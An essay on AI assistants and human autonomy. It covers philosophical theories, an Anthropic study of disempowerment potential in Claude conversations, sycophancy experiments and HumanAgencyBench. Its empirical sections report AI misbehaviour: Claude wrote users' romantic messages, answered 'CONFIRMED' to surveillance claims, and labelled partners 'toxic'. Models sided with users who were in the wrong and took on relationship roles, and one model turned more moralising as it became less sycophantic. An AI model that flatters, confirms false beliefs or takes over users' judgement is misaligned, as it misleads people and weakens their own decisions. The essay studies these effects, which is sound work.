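### False beliefs about humanlike chatbots

Beatrice Marchegiani argues that talking to a chatbot can reduce autonomy even if nobody is trying to influence the user. *Undisclosed Conversational AIs* (Marchegiani, 2024) is about people who can't tell that they are talking to a machine. Her 2025 paper in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy* deals with false beliefs about chatbots' human attributes. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* argues that conversations with chatbots are likely to undermine users' autonomy, because they are likely to make users falsely believe that chatbots have some human attributes, and such beliefs undermine autonomy.

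The second step depends on a gap between what people intend and what they do. Suppose a user stays up past midnight because she thinks her AI companion will be hurt if she leaves. Considering a friend's feelings is a good rule, but if the companion has none, she loses sleep without being kind to anyone. A study of 582 posts about mental health from the online community around Replika, a companion app, found similar cases, in which users felt obliged to look after the chatbot's supposed needs, sometimes ahead of their own. The posts don't show how common this is.

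According to *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising Large Language Model-Based Conversational Agents* (2026), Marchegiani avoids calling it deception because deception may require an intention to mislead. Her argument is therefore useful for thinking about AI steering in general, which often happens without that intention.

One objection is that people don't really hold these beliefs. Roberts, in a study reported by Neuroscience News, suggests that users treat chatbots as fictional characters and pretend that they are trusted companions, knowing that little is morally at stake. A cinema audience can cry without believing that anybody has died. Roberts still warns that these characters may persuade people of falsehoods. If he is right, the argument fails for users who are only pretending but holds for anyone who doesn't know that a machine is answering.

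The claim that false beliefs undermine autonomy also needs a limit. Someone who misreads a timetable and misses her train acts on a false belief, but she is no less autonomous than the other passengers. Marchegiani's argument is more convincing for beliefs that change what a person thinks she is doing, such as the belief that she is comforting a friend. These beliefs may also differ from the ones that lead people to follow advice. In a study by Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, people who credited ChatGPT with more knowledge and reasoning were more likely to accept its advice, while those who credited it with feelings were slightly less likely to. Believing that a chatbot is competent makes a person easier to steer, and that belief is often true.

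### Four cases

Suppose a driver always follows her navigation app. An employee stays in the default pension plan, which he would have chosen anyway. A woman sends her brother an AI-written apology word for word. A contented person lets an assistant make all her decisions and endorses every one.

| Case | Hierarchical | Historical | Reasons-responsive | Relational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | Autonomous if she is content to drive this way | Autonomous if she would accept how the habit formed | Only if she would ignore a bad instruction | Autonomous unless someone with power over her imposes the app |
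| Default | Autonomous | Autonomous, since the default didn't create her wish to save | Only if she would have noticed a bad plan | Autonomous if she can really opt out |
| Apology | Autonomous if she wants her remorse to move her | Autonomous if she would accept where the thoughts came from | Only if she would have corrected a false line | Doubtful if she no longer trusts her own words |
| Contented delegate | Autonomous | Depends on how she became content | Not if she would endorse anything | Not on the stronger versions |

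The driver chose her destination and handed over only the choice of route, so most people will think her autonomous. She gives up some competence. In a road experiment, drivers with spoken and visual guidance were worse at orienting themselves and recognising the route than drivers with paper maps. That matters little as long as she would still stop if the guidance led her to a flooded road.

The case is different if she drives for Uber. Susser and colleagues describe how the company showed drivers maps that mixed current demand with forecasts, lined up the next passenger before a trip ended, and displayed messages such as "you're $10 away from making $330!" when drivers tried to log off. She may follow the app as readily as the private driver does, but Uber wants more cars on the road and lower fares, while she does better when cars are scarce. A relational theorist will ask who sets the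 terms and what she loses by refusing. Christman would ask whether she would still accept her habit of driving one more trip if she knew how the habit started.

Suppose 50 of 100 employees join the pension plan when they have to opt in, and 90 stay in it when they have to opt out. If automatic enrollment doesn't put off anyone who would have opted in, 50 of the 90 would have joined either way and the other 40 are members because of the default. The employer can't tell the two groups apart, because all 90 did nothing. Only the reasons-responsive test distinguishes those among the 50 who read the letter and saw no reason to object from those who threw it away unopened and would also have stayed in a terrible plan.

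Susser and colleagues add that hidden influence can wrong someone even if it doesn't change her choice, because people want to make up their own minds as well as get the right result. An openly explained default doesn't raise that worry, even though nobody can read every letter. Dworkin thinks we should judge autonomy over long stretches of a life, and on that view, leaving a letter unopened now and then doesn't make someone less autonomous.

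In the apology case, the woman regrets how she refused her brother, asks a chatbot for a draft, reads it, agrees with it and sends it. If she would have deleted a sentence that wasn't true, she passes the first three tests. The case bothers people because her brother wanted her words. Susser and colleagues quote the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who wants to choose his own furniture and write his own lectures so that they reflect his own taste and thinking, even though a decorator or a talented graduate student might do it better.

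Scanlon gives her a good reason to write the apology herself. But she can autonomously ignore that reason, just as he could autonomously hire a decorator, even if the result is a poor apology. Her autonomy is more doubtful if her regret came from the draft along with the wording, or if she used the draft because she has come to believe that nothing she writes herself is good enough.

### In defence of influence

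The theories allow for influence because everyone is influenced from birth. Cavalli's *How To Protect Human Autonomy In An Age Of AI* quotes the philosopher Cornelius Castoriadis, who called the idea of an autonomous person outside all external influence "a philosophical fantasy". The Cosmos Institute's *Is algorithmic mediation always bad for autonomy?* argues that courts, schools and markets all make some decisions easier and others harder, and that nobody thinks this alone stops people from running their own lives. Susser and colleagues follow the philosopher Joseph Raz in calling an autonomous person only part author of her life.

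We should therefore compare steered decisions with the ones people make without AI. The woman would probably have answered her brother late in the evening, tired and cross, without knowing much about his finances. A good assistant could point out that he has lost his job, that she hasn't asked what the money is for, and that she regretted the last two messages she sent after midnight. This would leave her better informed and less impulsive, which can make her more autonomous on all four theories. *Safeguarding Autonomy* even mentions cases in which manipulation may improve autonomy. The friends who post articles about calories could be an example, since they help the martini lover do what she thinks she should.

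So the first premise is false if "her own" values must be free of outside influence. It can still be true if they only have to be values she would accept after honest reflection. In that case, AI steering is objectionable only when it fails that test.

Cavalli thinks AI systems differ from other influences. People can identify the author and message of a speech or an advertisement and refuse them, whereas AI systems continually change the surroundings in which someone forms her preferences, with no single identifiable author. He exaggerates the contrast a little, since customs and languages have no single author either, though customs don't adjust to one person's weak moments. He also proposes a scale of autonomy from complete determination to self-determination, which fits the evidence better than a yes or no. If a nudge changes the decision of one or two people in a hundred, it would be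 odd to say that it abolished everyone's autonomy.

### How far one act of consent reaches

Another defence of delegation is that if a person freely decides to let someone else decide, the later decisions seem to carry out her will. The standard example is Ulysses in Homer's *Odyssey*. He wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he orders his crew to plug their ears with wax, tie him to the mast and bind him tighter if he begs for release. Dworkin uses the story to show that interfering with someone's freedom can respect his autonomy. When the crew refuse to release Ulysses, they are doing what he decided when he could think clearly.

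Ulysses' consent was unusually good. He knew the danger and what the crew would do. His orders covered one decision for a short time, and the crew gained nothing by keeping him tied up. The woman who switched on automatic answers months ago gave much broader consent. It covers replies on subjects that hadn't come up yet, from a program its maker can change, for as long as she forgets the setting is on.

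If each automatic reply independently has a 99% chance of being one she would have approved, the chance that she would have approved all of the first hundred is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so at least one was probably a message she would have rejected. Her consent can still be meaningful, because people can agree to a policy knowing that it will sometimes go wrong, and one error in a hundred may be fine for confirming dentist's appointments. But that is consent to an error rate for one kind of message. If she was thinking of dentists when she agreed, she is unlikely to have also accepted a 1% chance of wrongly turning down her brother.

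Her consent also weakens when the assumptions behind it stop being true. An update may change the program, her brother may lose his job, or she may forgive him. Asking her again about every message would make delegating pointless, so a sensible compromise is to ask again when the subject, the stakes or the program changes substantially.

*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) recommends that any delegation of decisions be explicit, intended and generally not secret. Delegation that was switched on by default would hardly qualify, because the default would have steered people into the consent that is supposed to justify the steering. *Self++* (2026), a framework for AI in extended reality, goes further and says that decision support should let people judge how the system weighs things, adapt as their goals change, and remain subject to their consent and override.

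Ulysses would have drowned if he had been able to override his own orders, so he wanted his crew to disobey him. A gambler who asks her bank to block payments to casinos likewise wants the bank to refuse if she changes her mind. This kind of self-binding works only if the person can't undo it, at least until the danger has passed. But most people who delegate to an AI want to save time, not protect themselves from temptation. Ulysses's example is no reason to make it hard for them to stop, and a company that cites it to justify a hard-to-cancel assistant is misapplying it.

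### The contented delegate

Now suppose the woman agreed at the start to let an assistant decide everything for her, including her work, meals, friends and replies. She approves of each decision when she hears about it, nothing is hidden from her, and she can stop whenever she likes.

Dworkin accepts that a person could identify with a life of acting on other people's commands, and on his theory we couldn't object that such a life lacks autonomy. He has a good reason for accepting this, because if autonomy required independence, then loyalty, love and religious vows would count against it. John Stuart Mill took the opposing view in *On Liberty* (1859), arguing that someone who sells himself into slavery gives up the freedom that would justify letting him choose. They can both be partly right about the delegate, since her decision to delegate may be fully autonomous while the life that follows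 is less so.

Her approval, which would normally settle the matter, is poor evidence here. In experiments at Lund University, people chose the more attractive of two photographed faces, and the researchers then handed them the other photo. Most didn't notice, and went on to explain why they had picked it. People can evidently endorse and give reasons for decisions they never made. *When AI shapes our choices without us noticing* describes a related "autonomy paradox", in which personalised options make people feel more in control while steering them.

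Suppose an assistant makes 100 decisions for a user in a month, and 90 of them fit her values. If she would approve those 90 and object to eight of the other ten, she approves 92 decisions, about 98% of which fit. If she would approve all 100, only 90% of the decisions she approves fit, the same share we would expect without asking her. But if the assistant is good enough that it never makes a decision she would object to, an observer may not be able to tell whether she would have objected to a bad one.

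That is why this case is harder than the other three. The driver, the employee and the woman who apologises each delegate one thing and go on judging the rest of their lives, so they have somewhere to stand when they assess it. The delegate's assistant may have shaped the standards by which she approves of it. The hierarchical theory takes her approval at face value. Christman's asks how she came to give it, but she would have to answer using the same judgement that is in question. A strong relational theorist will compare her with a wife who happily defers to her husband in everything, although it isn't clear that an assistant with no wishes of its own can dominate anyone. (The company behind it could.)

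The reasons-responsive test seems the most useful here because someone can try it out. A person who delegates decisions to an assistant could agree to have it occasionally propose something that plainly conflicts with what she cares about, and see whether she objects before it takes effect. If she does, she is more like an owner who employs a good manager than a person who has stopped governing herself, and there is little reason to deny that she is autonomous. If she accepts those proposals, her contentment doesn't support calling her autonomous.

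But passing once wouldn't be enough. The Cosmos Institute worries that technologies that replace judgement will produce people who keep the status of autonomous individuals without the habits that autonomy requires. Without practice, the delegate who objects to a proposal this year might accept the same one in five years and be just as content.

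## Signs of lost autonomy in real conversations with AI assistants

To find out whether anyone is becoming like the contented delegate that philosophers imagine, researchers need records of what people ask their assistants and how the assistants respond. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week of December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which gave them access to data that outsiders rarely see, but the company was also studying its own product.

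### Situational disempowerment

Sharma and colleagues call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are false, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a development project that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince her that the area is degraded scrubland when it is home to endangered species. It might inform her accurately but pressure her into thinking economic needs should come first, against her own values. Or she might know the facts and her own values but, short of time, have a chatbot write a public comment that misstates her position.

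"Situational" means that the researchers ignore how many options a person has in life, so a prisoner who understands his position and acts on his values within it is not disempowered. Losing a skill doesn't count as disempowerment by itself, as when someone who has GPS can no longer navigate by the stars. Deferring to an adviser counts only if the advice leads to false beliefs or to choices that don't fit the person's values.

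This definition is broader than most philosophical accounts of autonomy, since it counts even trivial false beliefs. It is also hard to apply, because a person's values are seldom clear from a transcript. Sharma and colleagues therefore mainly measured disempowerment potential, meaning features of a conversation that could lead to disempowerment. They compare this to the position of a doctor, who controls a patient's treatment and much of what the patient knows about his illness. That control creates the potential for disempowerment, but whether the patient is worse off depends on how the doctor uses it. If the woman from the loan example asks Claude whether her brother is manipulating her, whether she is wrong to refuse him and exactly what to write, the conversation has all three kinds of disempowerment potential, even if every answer is good.

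### How Claude rated the conversations

To protect users' privacy, the researchers had AI models read the conversations. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed those with little relevance, such as purely technical work, and those in which the user had malicious aims. That left 110,233 of the 1,499,397 conversations, or about 7%.

A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each kind of potential in each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe. For actions, asking "should I send this now?" is mild, regularly handing over some significant decisions is moderate, and handing over many decisions in several areas of life is severe. Opus also rated four things that might raise the risk: whether the user treated the AI as an authority, was emotionally attached to it, depended on it, or was in a vulnerable state. Where it found moderate or severe potential, it looked for signs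 that the harm had happened, such as the user expressing regret. Finally, it described the behaviour in each conversation, software grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarised each group.

Anthropic published the resulting rates.

| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
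| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases involving beliefs occur in 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily.

The rate varies widely by topic. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe disempowerment potential in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle (Anthropic's chart shows about 9.5%), and in roughly 5% of those on health or society and culture. In software development, which accounts for about 40% of Claude's use, the rate was under 1%. The average over all conversations is therefore a poor guide to the risk for someone who mostly asks Claude about her marriage.

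### How reliable the ratings are

One person labelled 50 conversations on all seven scales to check Opus's ratings. Opus matched their rating exactly 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. An error of one level matters a lot, because moderate potential for actions is about 50 times as common as severe. If Opus mistook one moderate conversation in 50 for a severe one, those mistakes could account for the whole severe rate, and a check on 50 conversations can't rule that out. In a separate test, the screening model made errors in the other direction, throwing out about 12% of the conversations that Opus would have rated moderate or severe on at least one scale. The severe rates are best read as rough orders of magnitude, and Sharma and colleagues warn against treating them as precise.

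Opus's authority scale was meant to identify users who submit to the AI, but it also mistakenly flagged many who had ordered Claude to call them "Master".

A more basic problem is that Opus, like Claude in the original conversation, has only the user's account. Suppose a woman describes her husband's behaviour and Claude says that he is abusive. Claude may have helped her see her situation clearly if he is, or helped to end a decent marriage if he isn't, and the transcript will often look the same either way. Similarly, a shy man who asks for the wording of a message may already know what he wants to say. A better judge wouldn't solve this, because the missing information isn't in the transcript. The researchers would have to interview the users, which they recommend for future work.

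### Scripted messages and "it wasn't me"

In one group of conversations, Claude wrote users' romantic messages over 50 to 100 or more exchanges. It supplied the exact words and emojis, told users to wait three or four hours before sending, and estimated their chances. Users came back before nearly every message to ask what to say, and sent the text with few or no changes.

Where beliefs were at risk, Claude often agreed too strongly with what the user already suspected, most commonly about what somebody else was thinking or feeling. It seldom made things up, but in extreme cases it answered "CONFIRMED" to stories of surveillance by relatives or intelligence agencies. These conversations tended to escalate, with each confirmation supporting a bigger claim. In conversations about values, Claude called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave them. Anthropic stresses that Claude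 wasn't pushing its views on unwilling people, since users asked for these verdicts and for scripts, and seldom objected to them.

Opus found signs of actual disempowerment in 0.048% of conversations (roughly 720) for beliefs and 0.018% (roughly 270) for actions. That is about a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment in beliefs, and about one in 50 of those with the same potential in actions. It found none for value judgements, though the researchers had no confirmed example to test that rating on. They think the true rates are higher, because someone who regrets a message may never return to the chatbot to say so.

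In about 50 conversations, people had sent messages written or coached by Claude to partners, former partners or relatives. Many regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". (The summarising model was told to give illustrative quotations, not exact ones, so these may not be anyone's precise words.) These users disowned what they had sent, unlike the woman who reads a drafted apology and agrees with it.

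This regret is the study's most direct evidence of lost authenticity, but it partly reflects how badly the messages turned out. Many had led to rejection, blocking or a worse quarrel, and someone whose scripted message won back a girlfriend would probably not complain that it wasn't really him. People who are still deceived would not express regret either, and most of those who had acted on a false belief, for instance by ending a relationship, went on believing it.

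### Approval now and regret later

Sharma and colleagues applied the same severity ratings to more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had given a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for each of the three kinds of lost autonomy got a larger share of thumbs up than average. The share was below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values, but above average when they had adopted a false belief and acted on it.

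The high ratings make sense because a confident script is a relief to someone who has been staring at an empty message for an hour, and she notices any harm later, if at all. A chatbot trained only on these ratings would learn to write more scripts. But the ratings don't prove that people prefer to be disempowered. Users rated whole conversations, only some users give ratings, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful answer.

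The researchers also tested a preference model, a program used to train chatbots that scores answers the way human raters would. Anthropic had trained this one to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Claude wrote 32 replies to each of 360 made-up conversations that invited it to take over someone's judgement, and the researchers looked at which replies the preference model scored highest. Picking replies by score barely changed how common disempowering ones were, so the preference model did little to encourage or prevent them.

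Experiments can show how agreement affects people, which transcripts can't. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, on average. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. Other members had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. A close friend might have been kinder than strangers on Reddit, and *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a reply to a letter about the work, accepts that any single human baseline is imperfect.

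The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an approving or a disapproving AI. On a seven-point scale, those who talked to the approving AI rated themselves about one point more in the right and were half a point less willing to make amends. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50% of those who had received approval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others. Believing that the reply came from a person rather than an AI made no difference to these judgements.

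Participants also trusted the approving AI more and said they were about 13% more likely to use it again. The paper's title calls this dependence, but wanting to use an AI again is much weaker than being unable to cope without it.

Every participant got either approval or disapproval, so the experiments can't show how much of the gap came from flattery and how much from criticism. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies, but people often took them as approval, which can also make flattery hard to recognise. Stanford University (2026) describes a test in which a user had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed. The model wrote that his actions "seem to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship, without ever telling him he was right.

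Developers can reduce flattery. A later Anthropic study of conversations from March and April 2026, quoted by Willison (2026), found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people sought personal guidance, including 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 to be less sycophantic and measured half as much sycophancy in its relationship guidance as in Opus 4.6's. Reducing sycophancy may have a downside, since Anthropic found Claude Sonnet 5 much less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but slightly more often discouraging or moralising. Less flattery also won't stop people from asking for scripts, and even a blunt ready-made message can replace the sender's own judgement.

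### The rise during 2025

Anthropic keeps conversations longer if users rated them, so Sharma and colleagues could use rated conversations to look back to late 2024. The share with moderate or severe potential to undermine the user's autonomy rose over the following year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

People asked Claude about relationships and other risky subjects more often as the year went on, but this can't fully explain the rise in disempowerment potential, because the rates also rose within those subjects. Users may have grown more willing to confide in Claude, or more vulnerable people may have started using it or rating it. Better models can also raise the rate without any change in how people are treated. If 40 of 1,000 rated conversations have disempowerment potential and 300 are complaints about errors, the rate is 4%. If a better model cuts the complaints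 to 100, the same 40 conversations are out of 800, and the rate is 5%.

The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. Sharma and colleagues doubt that the new models fully explain it, because the rates climbed over several months instead of jumping at once. But a separate test that doesn't depend on who was using the models provides evidence that they behaved differently.

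### Testing the assistants themselves

For *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models the same 3,000 messages from simulated users, 500 for each of six behaviours that the researchers think support human agency. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote the messages, and OpenAI's o3 graded the answers, taking points off for each fault.

| Behaviour | What the simulated user does | Average score |
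|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out crucial information | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Puts an odd value, such as a love of palindromes, ahead of something like money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Includes one false claim in a long paragraph | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the model to make a major life decision | 39.2% |
| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | 33.5% |
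| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes a close personal or professional relationship | 33.0% |

Claude 3.5 models scored about 90% on social boundaries, but the Claude 4 models scored 12% to 24%. So just before the rise in Anthropic's data, Claude had become much more likely to accept a role as someone's partner or adviser. This is consistent with the new models contributing to the rise, but doesn't prove it, because the benchmark's users were invented.

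Scores also varied widely by developer. On leaving important decisions to the user, Anthropic's models averaged 59.5% and xAI's 17.8%. Anthropic's models had the best overall scores but the worst score on value manipulation, 25.1%, because they tended to steer users away from their unusual values and towards conventional benefits.

Whether a high score is good for the user is debatable. In the test on decisions, the typical model hesitated, then recommended something, and lost points for it. But a friend who says "I'd take the job" when asked still leaves the decision to the person asking, and a chatbot that refuses to give an opinion may leave a worried person with less to think about. The 468 people who graded some of the answers also disagreed widely with each other, and o3's grades were closer to their average than a typical individual's were. Sturgeon and colleagues advise developers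 not to treat the scores as a target.

The benchmark gives every model the same questions, so differences in score come from the models and not from their users. The Claude study can't rule out the effect of differences between users. But the benchmark grades only one reply at a time, and the Claude study looks at only one conversation at a time. The theoretical paper *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) argues that such checks miss the main danger, because an adviser's influence grows as the user stops second-guessing it. An answer that would do little harm on the first day could do much more harm after a year. Anthropic says its safeguards also work mainly on individual exchanges, and that it may need to study each user's conversations together to catch patterns that build up over time.

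## Does being predicted and influenced by AI remove free will?

When people say "it wasn't me" about a message a chatbot wrote for them, they usually mean that the message didn't express their values. Some writers make the stronger claim that predicting and steering people threatens their free will. If AI had taken away the control that moral responsibility requires, the brother couldn't fairly blame the woman who tapped "Sorry, I can't".

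### Libertarians, compatibilists and sceptics

Philosophers' disagreements about free will are mostly about determinism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for incompatibilism* (2003) describes roughly as the claim that earlier conditions and the laws of nature together determine everything that happens.

Libertarians, in the philosophical rather than the political sense, think people have free will and that it requires choices which prior causes don't settle. For her choice to be free, the woman must have been able to ask what the money was for, even with exactly the same past, including her tiredness and the three buttons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002) sets out Peter van Inwagen's argument for this requirement. If determinism is true, our acts follow from the laws of nature and the remote past, and since neither is up to us, our acts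 aren't either. Critics reply that if nothing about the woman settles what she will do, whether she refuses or asks is a matter of luck. Many libertarians answer that she exercises control in the act of choosing, not beforehand.

Compatibilists think that free will can exist even if prior causes settle every choice. In *Reflections on Sam Harris’ “Free Will”* (2017), Dennett, a compatibilist, compares the ability to do otherwise with a car's ability to go faster. A car going 60 miles an hour can also do 80, but only if the driver presses harder on the accelerator. If we replayed the same moment with the pedal in the same position, the car would do 60 every time, and we wouldn't learn whether it can go faster. Similarly, to find out whether the woman could have lent the money, we should ask what she does when the reasons or circumstances vary a little.

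Sceptics think that nobody has free will. Some, called hard determinists, believe that determinism is true and rules out free will. Others think free will is impossible whether or not determinism is true. In a 2009 survey of philosophers that Dennett cites, 59% were compatibilists, 13% libertarians and 12% hard determinists.

### The argument from prediction

1. An AI system correctly foresaw what I would choose.
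2. It could do this only if something had already settled my choice.
3. If something had already settled my choice, I didn't choose freely.

So I didn't choose freely.

Suppose a friend who has eaten with you for ten years knows you will order the mushroom risotto, and you do. The friend knew this from watching you order it many times, and that knowledge didn't cause your order. If you had felt like fish that evening, the friend would have been wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) describes a similar case, in which someone secretly watches Kurt steal a colleague's lunch. Being watched doesn't make Kurt less responsible, and it's hard to see why being predicted would.

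Theologians face a harder version of this problem, because God can't be wrong. If God knew long ago that Kurt would steal the lunch, then Kurt could have left it alone only if he could have changed what God knew. An AI system's forecast doesn't raise this difficulty, because Kurt could prove it wrong by leaving the lunch alone.

A compatibilist will also reject the third premise. We can safely predict that an ordinary person would refuse a stranger's offer of money to torture someone, but we don't think less of that person for being predictable.

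A libertarian can reply that a successful forecast may be evidence that something had settled the choice, even though the forecast itself didn't settle it. The strength of that evidence depends on what the system predicts. Suppose a program estimates that people like the woman have a 90% chance of refusing a third loan, and 900 out of 1,000 such people refuse. Each of them may have had a 90% chance of refusing right up to the moment of decision, or 900 may have been certain to refuse and 100 certain to lend, with the program unable to tell them apart. The program's record would be the same in both cases, so it can't show whether anything had settled her decision.

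Accurate forecasts of one person's close decisions would be better evidence. If 20 decisions were all open, each with two equally likely options, a program would have about a one-in-a-million chance of predicting them all. A program that did this regularly would give a libertarian good reason to worry. But people are easiest to predict when they have firm habits or strong reasons, and many libertarians don't think those choices must be open for people to have free will. Robert Kane, for example, thinks that a few hard choices form a person's character, and that she can be responsible for what she later does because of that character, even if it leaves her no alternative.

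The philosopher Derk Pereboom thinks that even merely statistical physical laws are a problem for libertarians who hold that the person herself, and not just her reasons, causes a free choice. If physical laws give some part of an action a 32% probability, then over enough cases people would have to choose the action freely about 32% of the time, which Pereboom considers a wild coincidence. Timothy O'Connor replies that free choices may follow statistical laws too. Either way, the problem comes from physics and would exist even if nobody predicted people's choices.

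Being predictable can still leave a person open to exploitation. In *Response to De Caro, Lavazza, Lemos, and Pereboom* (2017), Dennett discusses experiments in which researchers used brain scans to predict simple choices. The only moral he draws is that nobody should play rock-paper-scissors for high stakes against those researchers while lying in their scanner. He adds that a fair lottery can draw the winning ticket before or after the tickets go on sale, as long as nobody can find out which ticket it is. Secrecy also protects a shopper who would pay up to $80 for shoes that normally cost $60. If the shop learns her limit and charges her $80, she chooses to buy the shoes as freely as before, but the shop has used what it knows about her to take an extra $20.

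### The argument from influence

Companies rarely make a forecast and then leave people alone. *Multimodal perceptual curation for cognitive autonomy in Generation Z decision making* notes that recommendation algorithms may shape choices as well as predict existing tastes. That suggests another argument:

1. What the system showed me caused my choice.
2. I didn't choose what it would show me.
3. If causes I didn't choose brought about my choice, I didn't choose freely.

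So I didn't choose freely.

The third premise covers far more than AI. People don't choose their parents, their first language or the weather on the day they meet their future spouse. Either unchosen causes destroy free will, in which case people already lacked it before computers existed, or they don't, in which case AI can't destroy it merely by being one of the causes.

The philosopher Galen Strawson argues that nobody has ever had free will. How someone acts depends on what she is like, so to be ultimately responsible for an act, she must be responsible for what she is like. She would need to have chosen her character for reasons, and before that to have chosen to be the sort of person those reasons would move, and so on without end. Since nobody can make infinitely many choices, nobody is ultimately responsible for anything. If Strawson is right, AI has not taken away anyone's free will.

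Dennett thinks this sets too high a standard for control. No controller can control everything, including everything that made it what it is. If that meant it controlled nothing, then thermostats and pilots would control nothing either. Alfred Mele objects that responsibility applies first to actions and only secondarily to the character behind them.

People who doubt that free will exists can still object to a slanted feed. Spinoza denied free will in the seventeenth century, but he thought people could be more or less self-determining, depending on how far true ideas govern their emotions. A woman who resents her brother because a summary left out that he had lost his job is less self-determining in this sense, even if nobody has free will.

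A libertarian might answer the dilemma by arguing that unchosen causes are harmless as long as they leave a person able to choose, and that AI removes that ability. The effects measured so far don't suggest that this happens often, since ordinary nudges and covert persuasion by a chatbot each swayed only about one or two people in a hundred. An average can't show whether those few people could still have chosen otherwise, but it couldn't show that for people swayed by a poster or a neighbour's remark either.

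So the argument has to rest on the kind of influence. A compulsion that no reason could overcome is a much better candidate for destroying free will than a suggestion that someone can consider and reject. Another candidate is an influence that breaks the link between choosing and getting. *Freedom under algorithms*, which is about workers whose managers are algorithms, imagines a woman who always orders the healthiest dish on the menu and always receives something else, apparently at random. She can make as many choices as she likes, but she can't use them to become healthier. A courier is in a similar position if her app keeps changing what she earns for reasons she can't discover. (Whether it matters that somebody planned an influence is a separate question, and it affects who deserves the blame.)

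### The argument from lost alternatives

1. A person is morally responsible for what she did only if she could have done otherwise.
2. The system hid the other options, so she couldn't have done otherwise.

So she isn't responsible, and if free will is the control that responsibility requires, she lacked it.

Almost all philosophers accepted the first premise until *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (Frankfurt, 1969) argued that it is false. In Frankfurt's example, Black wants Jones to perform a certain act but would rather not intervene unless he has to. If Jones is about to choose something else, Black will use hypnosis, a potion or direct interference with Jones's brain to make him choose the act. Jones chooses it for his own reasons, so Black does nothing. Jones had no alternative, yet he is as responsible as he would have been without Black.

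Frankfurt noted that a machine could take Black's place. Suppose the woman's bank wants to keep her savings and gives her an assistant that reads her drafts. If it detects that she is about to decide to lend, it will show her a message certain to change her mind. No real assistant can do this, but the example only requires that one could. That evening she decides to refuse because she thinks her brother should sell his car first. The assistant detects no sign that she is about to decide to lend, so it does nothing. She couldn't have decided to lend, but it would be strange to excuse her for that reason, because the assistant had no part in her decision.

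Some critics reply that she still had a small alternative, a "flicker of freedom". She could have begun to lean towards lending, in which case the assistant, rather than she, would have caused the refusal. John Martin Fischer answers that this alternative is too slight to explain why she is responsible, because in it something merely happens to her.

Others say that she kept a general ability to lend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of Wilderness Tim, who is stranded miles from any car. He can still drive in the sense that he knows how, though not in the sense that he could do it now. An idle assistant likewise leaves the woman's general ability to lend intact, and perhaps responsibility requires only that. Frankfurt's defenders object that general ability isn't what people traditionally meant by being able to do otherwise.

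The most influential reply concerns how the assistant knows when to stay idle. The assistant might rely on a sign, such as the woman spending half an hour looking at savings accounts. If the sign guarantees that she will refuse, then a prior cause has settled her choice, and a libertarian won't agree that she is responsible. If her refusal isn't guaranteed, she could still have decided to lend.

Pereboom tries to avoid this problem with the example of Joe, who is thinking about cheating on his taxes. Joe can decide against it only if a strong moral reason comes to mind, and a device in his brain would detect that reason and make him cheat anyway. No such reason occurs to him, although one could have at any moment, so he decides to cheat without the device intervening. Pereboom argues that nothing settled Joe's decision in advance, yet Joe couldn't have decided to be honest. Philosophers still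 disagree about whether the example works.

Even if Frankfurt is right, his example is a poor model of most software. Black and the imaginary assistant don't affect what happens, whereas an app that hides an option has already changed what the user sees. Frankfurt's replacement for the principle is more useful here. He proposes that a person isn't responsible for what she did if she did it *only because* she couldn't have done otherwise. If the woman would have refused even if she had seen the missing buttons, their absence doesn't excuse her.

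The second premise is also doubtful, because hiding an option seldom makes it impossible. The woman can still type her own reply or phone her brother, but she often doesn't know about the hidden option. Suppose her bank offers interest-free loans to people who have lost their jobs, but its app never shows her the offer. She isn't to blame for failing to tell her brother about it, because she had no way of knowing. Ignorance is a long-accepted excuse, and it doesn't require any loss of free will. Kurt would have had the same excuse if he had reasonably mistaken the lunch for his own.

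### Libet's experiments and Dennett's reply

Cavalli's essay on autonomy and AI also discusses a threat to free will from neuroscience. If the brain decides before the person consciously does, people may only be explaining decisions they never consciously made, and AI would have little conscious control to take away.

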